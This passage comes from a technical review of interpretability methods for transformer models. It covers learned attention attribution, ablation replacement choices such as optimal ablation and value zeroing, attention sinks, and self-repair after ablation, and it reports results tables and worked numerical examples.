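where the sum runs over every layer l and head h. Aₗₕ(s) is the total attention that head h in layer l pays to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the generated text. If all the coefficients are equal, this reduces to average attention.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. For each example, they ablated 32 random sets of sources, including each source in a set with probability one half. They chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated best with the log-odds of the generated text under these ablations. This took 64,000 runs. An approach that fits a new model to each example needs at least 32 runs per example for similar accuracy, so AT2 requires fewer runs overall after about 2,000 examples.

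The paper defines the ablation as removing sources from the input, describes the method as hiding their tokens with an attention mask in all layers and heads, and says in an appendix that attention scores are set to zero. The mask is the most likely reading, because a score of zero before the softmax would still give a token some weight, as in AtMan, and deleting tokens would not require any change to the attention.

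They evaluate AT2 with two measures:

- The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the generated text after removing the k sources with the highest scores. They use k = 5.
- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation, over many random ablations, between the actual probability of the text and the sum of the scores of the sources that remain.

The AT2 experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini for questions and summaries based on a supplied text, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to study how its answers depended on its earlier reasoning. AT2 beat average attention and gradients, and performed about as well as fitting a separate model to each example with many ablations. Average attention was particularly poor for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients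 learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half as long as one ordinary run.

This partly answers the 2019 dispute. Attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of ablation, but only after a researcher has used real ablations to find out which heads' weights are predictive. A large coefficient doesn't show that a head causes the effect, since its attention may fall on words that other heads use.

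Both measures evaluate AT2 on the same kind of ablation it was trained on, so a high score means that AT2 predicts the effects of suppression well, not that suppression identifies the right sources. For example, when AT2 attributes an answer to earlier thoughts, it estimates only direct effects, because the thoughts stay fixed.

Removing half the sources at random handles redundancy better than removing them one at a time. When either of two sentences is enough for an answer, removing one has an effect only if the other is also missing. This happens in half of cases, so each sentence is credited with about half of their joint effect. However, the model then reads texts with half their content missing, which are less like its training data than a text with one gap.

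Other low-compute approximations work backwards from the output and divide it among the inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in BERT, one such method, LRP, more closely matched the effect of leaving out individual features when it treated the attention weights as constants and followed only the value vectors.

### Predicting which regions of an image matter

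In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models that reason about images. They divide each image into 16 to 128 regions by grouping similar patches, and ablate a region by setting its attention scores to minus infinity in all layers and heads. As in AT2, they learn one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each. They can then show which regions support each reasoning step while the model is still writing.

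These are their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The learned coefficients match the best of the slower methods in about a hundredth of the time. The results for the other three models are similar.

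Random scores reach an LDS of 0.31 even though they contain no information about the image. This is probably because the scores, drawn between 0 and 1, are all positive, so their sum is larger when more regions remain, and the generated text is usually more probable then too. Any method with positive scores benefits in the same way. Average attention, at 0.40, is therefore only slightly better than random scores, and an LDS is hard to interpret without a random baseline.

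The coefficients transferred less well than in AT2. When Kang and colleagues trained them on one kind of task and tested them on another, the LDS fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65. Training on a mixture of tasks restored it.

A more serious limitation is that Kang and colleagues trained their estimator only on examples that the model answered correctly. On incorrect traces, the match between predicted and actual effects got worse from about 20% of the way through. They also report that attributions move between regions more in failed reasoning than in successful reasoning, and interpret this as the model repeatedly changing its visual evidence. That may be right, but a less accurate estimator could also cause this movement. Running real ablations on a sample of failed traces would show which explanation is correct.

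### Deleting steps and fitting a causal model

Wei and colleagues propose AttriCoT, which deletes a step from the trace and measures the change in the average log-probability of each later step. They criticise the suppression method in *Thought Anchors* on two grounds.

They first object that the KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the words the model might have written, so it doesn't isolate the effect on the words it did write. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and suppression changes these to 50%, 10% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.42, but if the trace contains the first word, that word's probability hasn't changed. Unlike the KL divergence, a change in log-probability also has a sign, which shows whether suppression made a word more or less likely.

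Their other criticism is that *Thought Anchors* removes only one sentence at a time and has no way to use further ablations. AttriCoT instead fits a linear structural causal model, a set of equations that give each step's log-probability in terms of which earlier parts are present:

log-probability of step t = γₜ + Σ βₛₜ·(1 if part s is present, otherwise 0).

The sum runs over all earlier parts, including those of the prompt, and βₛₜ is the importance of part s to step t.

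In the default version, which also removes one part at a time, fitting this model gives the same result as subtracting one log-probability from another. There are as many different equations as unknowns, and Wei and colleagues use no regularisation, so the fit is exact. Let ℓ be the log-probability of step t in the full trace, and ℓₛ its log-probability without part s. The equations for these two cases differ only by βₛₜ, so βₛₜ = ℓ − ℓₛ.

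The model can contribute only when there are more ablations. An extended version also deletes random pairs of parts, using twice as many runs. The table shows the results on school mathematics problems for four reasoning models. Each number is the area under a curve showing how far a step's log-probability falls as up to 20% of the earlier parts are deleted, highest-ranked first, so higher numbers are better.

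| Method | DeepSeek Llama-8B | DeepSeek Qwen-14B | DeepSeek Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single deletions | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, singles and pairs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| KL divergence without logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| KL divergence with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Zeroing in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

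Adding pairs improved the results by less than 1%. With 100 parts, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the extended version tests about 100 of them, so it would usually miss a particular pair of redundant steps. A linear model could not represent redundancy properly even with a complete set of pairs, because it has no term for how the effect of one step depends on another.

AttriCoT outperforms the KL versions by 3% to 19% when those versions omit the logarithm. This advantage comes from the choice of outcome measure, since Wei and colleagues describe realigning the tokens after removing text, which indicates that their KL versions also delete steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether deleting steps is better than suppressing attention to them. The two methods should give similar results, because they differ mainly in the position numbers of the later tokens.

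The evaluation also favours AttriCoT. A ranking scores better the more the log-probability falls when its top steps are removed, and AttriCoT ranks steps by how much deleting each one lowers the log-probability, so its first choice is always the best possible. The result is more informative further along the curve, where several steps are missing at once. On logic puzzles, the KL version without the logarithm did slightly better than AttriCoT for Qwen3-8B, 292.4 to 291.7.

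Wei and colleagues also found that *Thought Anchors* describes taking the logarithm of each divergence before averaging, but the published code does not do this. For Qwen3-8B, omitting the logarithm raised the result from 98.5 to 161.3, a much larger difference than that between AttriCoT and the better KL version. The logarithm gives very small divergences a large influence on the average, so a sentence's score can depend heavily on tokens that suppression barely affected.

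The last row of the table shows a shortcut meant to avoid a full run for every step. Wei and colleagues zeroed the attention weights on a step in a single layer, renormalised the rest, and sent the result through that layer's feed-forward network and directly to the output. Even with the best layer for each model, this reached only 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's score. The shortcut may have done poorly because the step's content could still arrive through attention in the other layers, or because it skipped all the processing that normally follows the chosen layer.

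## How the replacement for removed attention changes the result

When a researcher suppresses attention to an input feature, such as a sentence, the softmax shares its weight among the remaining tokens. Zeroing the weight without renormalisation instead replaces the feature's contribution with a vector of zeros, and head ablation replaces a whole head's output with zeros. In each case, the model computes its output partly from the replacement, so a change in the output may not come only from the loss of the feature.

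Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the effect of an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the removed component carried about this input. Spoofing is the effect of whatever the replacement adds. It can make the model treat the input as a different one, or put the model in an off-distribution state in which later layers behave erratically. Measuring what a feature contributes requires the deletion effect alone, but an ablation measures the two together.

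### Black squares in photographs

Spoofing is easy to see in image classifiers. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so researchers usually remove part of an image by painting it black. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token with its own position code, so researchers can leave tokens out instead. For the remaining tokens, this is equivalent to blocking all attention to the missing ones in every layer.

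Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared the two ways of removing 16 × 16 pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and dropped the same patches from the input to ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million.

With a random half of each image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in black squares looks a little like. The transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, and after a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions mostly had little to do with the original ones. When the transformer's prediction changed,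 the new class was usually related to the old one, such as sea slug instead of flatworm.

This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Jain and colleagues then retrained both models on images with a random half of the patches removed. After retraining, blacking out patches flipped the ResNet's decisions much less often, while the transformer behaved much as before. The missing patches held as much information as they had in the first experiment, so many of the original flips probably came from the unfamiliar black squares. Some of the improvement may also have come from the ResNet learning to rely on more of the image when trained on incomplete images.

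Jain and colleagues call the distortion introduced by the replacement missingness bias, and it can make an explanation unreliable. LIME, a common explanation method, repeatedly blanks out regions of an image and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top regions agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

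They then removed the top-ranked regions and counted decision flips, much as Serrano and Smith did with words. For ResNet-50, four rankings did about equally well: its own, one from an identical network trained from a different random start, one from the transformer, and a random one. When they tested the transformer, its own ranking clearly beat the other three. A removal test can therefore fail to show that a ranking is good if the replacement itself causes most of the flips. Serrano and Smith's test did not have this problem, because their rankings did differ from random order.

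### Finding the least disruptive constant

A component inside the model, such as a head, can't simply be dropped like an input token, because later layers need a vector from it as input. Researchers usually replace its output with zeros, its mean output over a dataset, or its output on another input chosen at random, which is called resampling. None of these replacements depends on the current input, so they all remove the component's information about that input and differ only in how much they disturb the model.

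Li and Janson therefore propose using the constant that disturbs it least. Write M(X) for the model's ordinary prediction on an input X, and M(X, a) for its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a. Their optimal ablation uses

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where L is the loss between the two predictions and E is the average over the inputs in the task.

No input-independent replacement gives a smaller average loss than the best constant, a*. Let g(a) be the average loss with the constant a, so g(a*) is the minimum of g. Replacement with zeros gives g(0), and replacement with the mean gives g at the mean. Resampling draws a at random, so its loss is an average of values of g and can't be lower than g(a*). The proof applies only to replacements that are independent of the input, because others could pass on some of the information that the ablation was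 meant to remove.

Suppose a component outputs 9 for half of the inputs and 11 for the other half, the model's prediction is this number, and the loss is the squared difference from the original output. Replacing the output with 10, the best constant, gives an average loss of 1. Resampling, which replaces it with the output for a randomly chosen input, is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average loss is 2. Replacing the output with zero gives an average loss of 101, of which 100 comes from using a number far outside the usual range and only 1 from losing the distinction between 9 and 11.

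The mean is the best constant in this example because the model is linear and the loss is squared. In a deep network, the average of two normal states may be a state that never occurs, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

They tested the methods on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". As a reference, they used counterfactual replacement, which gives a component the output it would have had if the sentence contained different names. Like the substitutions in Vig and colleagues' gender study, this keeps the rest of the sentence intact. The results cover attention heads and feed-forward blocks:

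| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from this replacement (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampled output | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean output | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about 89% of the loss that replacing it with zeros caused. Deleting information about the input can't explain that 89%, because the better constant carries no more of that information than zeros do. Using zeros also considerably changed the components' ranking by importance, so a researcher who removes the five "most important" heads could pick different heads depending on the replacement.

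Counterfactual replacement is an imperfect standard because it depends on the input, so it may leave useful information in place, and because it requires a suitable altered sentence for every example. The correlation of 0.907 shows that two careful methods mostly agree, which is reassuring but does not prove that either is right.

A limitation for attribution is that optimal ablation assigns zero importance to any component that gives the same output on every input in the dataset, even if the model would fail without it. The best constant replacement is then the component's own output, so replacing it changes nothing. A head that detects English, for example, would score zero on a dataset of English texts. The method measures what a component contributes by distinguishing between the inputs the researcher chose, which is often the right quantity to measure.

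### Keeping the weights and removing the content

The choice of replacement also matters for single tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) uses a method called value zeroing to measure how much one token depends on another. To find how much token i depends on token j in a given layer, the method replaces j's value vector with zeros in every head and leaves all the attention weights unchanged. It then runs the rest of the layer, including its residual connection and feed-forward network, and takes the cosine distance between the new output vector for token i and the original.

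Within the weighted sum, value zeroing is the same as zeroing token j's attention weight without renormalising. It was chosen because removing token j from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys, and so the attention between the remaining tokens. Value zeroing keeps that attention pattern fixed and removes only j's content.

Their test used grammar, where it is clear which word a model needs. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid the verb and asked BERT to choose between "do" and "does". The cue word is "pictures", which alone determines the answer. BERT was right for 96% of such sentences, so it must have been using the cue words. Yet in every layer, the attention weights from the hidden word's position were worse than random scores at identifying them. Value zeroing identified them better than the other methods for measuring how tokens mix.

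Mohebbi and colleagues made two further comparisons. They trained small classifiers to read "singular" or "plural" from the hidden word's vector at each layer, and checked whether the layers where this worked best were also those in which the cue words had high scores. They also replaced each word in the input with an "unknown" token and compared the resulting fall in BERT's confidence with each method's scores. The table gives rank correlations for BERT before any fine-tuning:

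| Score | With the layer classifiers | With replacing words in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Attention weight | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Attention weight combined with the length of the transformed value vector | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement over attention weights already appears in the third row, so a large part of what the weights miss is the size of the vectors they multiply. The correlations in the middle column compare only 12 layers, which makes them imprecise. The 0.26 in the last column is the highest of any method tested, but still low. Replacing a word with "unknown" can cause spoofing of its own, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to value zeroing.

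### Why softmax models form attention sinks

In many transformers, the largest attention weights go to tokens with very little content, such as the first token of the text or a full stop. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in widely used language models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

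The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero. Many heads are specialised and have nothing to contribute at most positions. At those positions, a head can still produce almost no output by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax transformers need an attention sink to solve one simple task. Each sequence starts with a token that has no content, and one later token is marked as a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position, it must output zero.

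The argument for a single attention layer is by contradiction. If an ordinary position put substantial weight on tokens with content, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, because the position's output must be zero whatever those tokens contain. But the trigger position has to average the same tokens, and it can't recover their content from value vectors that are nearly zero. Only the start token can have a value of zero without loss. So if the model's worst error is small enough, nearly all the attention at every ordinary position must go to the start token, with a probability as close to 1 as we like.

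For models with several layers, the theorem is weaker and guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some ordinary position. Ran-Milo also shows that the task needs no sink if softmax is replaced with ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zeros and does not force the weights to add up to 1. Consistent with this, trained models had strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU.

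The task is artificial, but it resembles what some real heads do. Ran-Milo describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Changing the softmax has a similar effect in full language models and in the small ones. Su and colleagues report that a version of softmax that lets the weights add up to less than 1 reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

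### The damage from blocking a sink

Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.9 and two other tokens weights of 0.06 and 0.04. The sink's value is 0 and the others are 5 and −2, so the pooled value is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. Value zeroing changes nothing, because the sink's value is already zero. Blocking attention to the sink multiplies the other weights by ten, which raises the pooled value to 2.2. The head now adds a much larger vector to the model's state, although the blocked token had added nothing to the pooled value.

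Renormalisation is therefore the more disruptive choice for a sink of this kind, even though Serrano and Smith adopted it to avoid off-distribution states. It can be less disruptive for other tokens, as it was in Zheng and colleagues' robot-control model.

In real models, the damage can be enormous. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B over a book of 65,000 tokens while limiting its attention to 1,024 tokens at a time:

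| Tokens available | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first four and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

In the last row, line breaks work almost as well as the opening words of the book, so the model needs something at the beginning to attend to, but it hardly matters what. The top two rows alone could wrongly suggest that the words themselves were essential for predicting text tens of thousands of tokens later. Models differ in how much they need these initial tokens. In another test, losing them raised perplexity from 9.59 to 3,360 for Llama-2-7B but only from 12.12 to 17.90 for Falcon-7B.

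Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast inside the model. In Llama-2-7B, up to four numbers in the model's internal state are thousands of times larger than the typical one, and they occur at the tokens that become sinks. The researchers replaced these numbers once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests:

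| Replacement for the very large numbers | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Their mean over other texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values did no harm. The unusually large values look like the most important in the whole model when they are replaced with zero, but irrelevant when they are replaced with their mean. Both results are correct, because the model depends on these values being there, but they are almost the same for every text and so can't explain why it treats one text differently from another. Sun and colleagues compare them to a bias term, the constant that a network layer adds whatever its input. Optimal ablation, like replacement with the mean, would give them an importance of about zero.

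A problem arises when the word being studied occupies the sink's position, as Geva and colleagues found with facts whose subject came first in the sentence. Many models add a special start token to every text, which keeps ordinary words out of the first position. Removing that token does not remove the sink, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that it weakens the sink only in the shallowest layers. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the start token with the 16th token. In Llama-2-7B, the sink score of the first position barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92, even though an ordinary token now stood there, and the start token also attracted a sink in its new position.

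A name at the start of a prompt could therefore seem decisive in a knockout only because of its position. Replacing it with another name would test its content without removing the attention sink. The researcher could also put neutral text before the name and repeat the knockout.

Sinks are not necessarily empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that they can carry global information and influence what a model writes. In a model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, the first token can't contain information about later text. But sinks also form at later tokens, such as the first full stop in Llama-2-7B, and these can contain information from the text before them.

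### How many tokens a model appears to need

The choice of replacement also affects estimates of how much of a text a model uses. Mudarisov and colleagues let every head, at every position and in every layer, keep only the N tokens with the largest attention weights. They then looked for the smallest N that raised the model's loss by no more than 5% on passages of 1,024 tokens. Their main experiments leave the kept weights unchanged, and a control renormalises them:

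| Model | Tokens needed without renormalisation | Tokens needed with renormalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 |

Gemma-7B seems to need more than a fifth of the passage without renormalisation, but less than 1% with it. The researchers could not confirm that the runs behind the two columns used the same passages, but using different passages is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

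The gap can arise even when one token carries all the information, as in the extreme case of 1,000 tokens with equal weights and identical value vectors. With renormalisation, keeping any one of them gives exactly the original output. Without it, a model that needs the output vector to have 90% of its original length has to keep 900 tokens. The larger count therefore depends partly on how much information the model needs and partly on how much total weight it needs to keep its vectors at their usual length.

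A few components may also account for much of Gemma-7B's large number. When Mudarisov and colleagues limited only its first layer to 128 tokens per head, the loss rose by 70.9%. Limiting a single head in that layer raised it by 62.1% on a smaller sample.

Renormalisation does not always lower the number of tokens needed. When tokens were ranked by weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, and a 10% increase in loss was allowed, Mistral-7B needed 9 tokens without renormalisation and 11 with it.

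The replacement can even change a conclusion about trends. In another experiment, models received a question whose answer depended on one supporting fact, with up to about 4,000 tokens of irrelevant background added. With renormalisation, Gemma-7B needed 32 tokens to stay within a fixed margin of its ordinary loss on the answer, both with and without the background. Without renormalisation, it needed 64 tokens when the background was absent and 760 when it was present, which on its own would look like strong evidence that competition from irrelevant text forces the model to attend more widely.

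The background still competed with the supporting fact for attention, since the fact fell in the attention ranking and received less weight as the background grew. With the permitted increase in loss doubled, the renormalised count did grow with the background, from 8 to 32. So the background probably increases the number of tokens that Gemma-7B needs, but by much less than the twelvefold rise without renormalisation suggests.

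## How later layers compensate for removed attention

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, an ablation changes the input to every later layer. Those layers then produce different outputs, which often make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Leakage can also make an effect look small, but it happens when the feature's information takes a route that was already open, not when other components change what they contribute.

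### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and studied the logit (the score before the final softmax) of the model's most probable next token.

A transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, normalises the sum and converts it into logits. If the scale of the normalisation is held fixed, each layer contributes a separate amount to a logit, called the layer's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues compared this with the total effect of ablating the layer. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, let later layers respond, and averaged the changes in the logit.

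In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they need. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

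Late feed-forward layers compensated differently, by lowering the logit of the most probable token less after an ablation than in the ordinary run. Attention layers made up more of the response to early ablations, but nearly all of the response to an ablation at layer 23 came from feed-forward layers.

When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. The relationship was weak for the earliest layers, which have almost no direct effect, and for the last layers, which have few later layers to compensate for them.

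Other researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the output can understate a contribution

Suppose an attention layer adds 4 units to the logit of an answer, and a later layer subtracts 2 because of this, so the logit is 2. If we ablate the attention layer, the later layer no longer subtracts 2. The logit therefore falls from 2 to 0, a drop of only 2, although the attention layer was contributing 4.

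A backup that becomes active only after the ablation can produce the same fall:

| Case | Attention layer | Later layer | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition, before ablation | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Opposition, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, before ablation | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The direct effect is 4 and the total effect is 2 in both cases, so we can't identify the cause from either number. With opposition, 2 is a fair measure of what the layer achieved in the ordinary run, because the −2 was only a response to it. With a backup, the layer supplied all 4 units, and the fall of 2 measures only how much the model would lose without it.

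Self-repair can also change how layers rank in importance. A layer that contributes 3 units without compensation would look more important in an ablation than this one, which contributes 4.

### Several mechanisms

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

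"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. The paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

One mechanism they identified is the final normalisation, which divides the model's internal vector by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and the remaining contributions count for more. For a head in the last layer, with no other component able to respond, the change in the logit is

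(S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the loss.

On average, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, and limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values out of the average.

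They also found neurons in the last feed-forward layer that normally lower the correct token's logit and lower it less after an ablation. Often only a few neurons accounted for most of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful one repaired 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to identify a fixed set that compensates.

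A more speculative proposal is that the current state serves as a provisional answer, and many layers correct whatever error remains in it. If an early head fails to do a task, a later head that can do the task would then correct the resulting error. This would explain backups without supposing that training prepared the model for ablation. But heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to benefit from self-repair, so the idea probably covers only some tasks.

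### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the components that compensate for a removed signal already oppose it in the unablated run, and their opposition weakens in proportion as the signal weakens.

Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers changed the activations of these neurons and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict.

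For a core neuron, let m be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the one presented. Setting the activation to v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the partner's signal. Between −1 and 1, they propose that a later component's contribution is

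E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is a constant. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B, for example, has a contribution of about −0.33 − 0.73λ on true statements. It opposes the correct verdict by 1.06 in the ordinary run and by 0.33 when the signal is gone, and supports it by 0.40 when the signal is reversed. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would stay flat at first and then rise.

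The formula also shows that setting an activation to zero doesn't always give a dose of zero. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the presented statement and 1 on its partner, setting it to 0 gives λ = 2·(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2, which is more than a full reversal. If the partner's activation is 2, the dose is −5. The same ablation can be much stronger on one prompt than on another, which might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. However, Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text. The response also flattens beyond −1, so the straight line can't predict what happens at −2 or −5.

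The researchers tested 81 later directions, each a fixed vector that a neuron or part of an attention head adds in varying amounts. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This shows that the directions respond to the core, but not whether they respond linearly. To test that, the researchers fitted lines at three doses and used them to predict the results at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve predicted the same results better, so the linear law is an approximation. Almost any smooth response would also look fairly straight over such a short range.

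The main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth. Of the 81 directions, 54 were feed-forward neurons and 26 belonged to attention heads. All the core components they altered were neurons. In a separate test on GPT-2, they altered the outputs of two heads that copy a name. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the law, all with a negative γ.

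None of these experiments changed attention weights, so extending the account to ablating them is an inference. It is reasonable because zeroing a weight also changes a head's output, and later layers respond to that output regardless of what changed it. But removing a word's contribution can change activations along many directions at once, and a single measure of its size may not describe the result.

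### Backups and opposition in the same models

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the compensating heads in GPT-2 as dormant backups. Its experiments used sentences in which the model must choose between two names. Removing three heads that copy the correct name lowered that name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while eight known backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs after the removal lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits, so their response offset part of the loss.

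These results fit the dose account better than the word "dormant" suggests, because the backups were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more heads. A head can also have a negative γ without opposing the correct answer. For example, a head whose contribution rises steadily from 0.57 to 1.68 as the signal weakens has a negative γ but helps the correct answer throughout. The GPT-2 results therefore support a gradual response better than they support the claim that every compensating head opposed the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

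In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each source contributed to the repair on a similar task. When they zeroed ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the name accounted for 0.32, all other components together for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. Some of the 0.51 could also come from weakened opposition, so the share from backups remains unclear, but the repair involved more than one mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues, by contrast, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, perhaps because their swaps changed the vector's length less than removing a head does.

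Self-repair also depended on model size. The table gives results in logits for the smallest and largest Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested. For the last column, they held the main compensating heads at their original outputs.

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in output | Fall with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
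| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the small model, removing heads that contributed 0.80 logits slightly improved the output. In the large model, about two-thirds of the removed contribution was lost from the output, and compensation offset the rest. Ablation therefore understated the heads' contribution far more in the small model. If this holds beyond one kind of sentence, evidence from small models may exaggerate how much of a head's contribution self-repair hides in larger models.

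### Freezing or recomputing later attention

After an ablation, later heads may attend to different positions. Researchers can let this happen or prevent it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the two choices full ablation and pattern-preserving ablation. Full ablation sets a head's output to zero and lets the model recompute everything after it. Pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

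1. Run the model normally and record every head's attention weights.
2. Set the chosen head's output to zero and run the model again, forcing all heads to use the recorded weights.

The measured effect of ablating a head can depend heavily on whether the model recomputes later attention weights or keeps them frozen. Suppose a later head attends to two words with values 5 and 0. A cue from an earlier head makes it give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so its output is 4. Without the cue, the weights would be 0.5 each and the output 2.5. Ablating the earlier head lowers this output by 1.5 if the model recomputes the weights, but has no effect on it if the weights are frozen.

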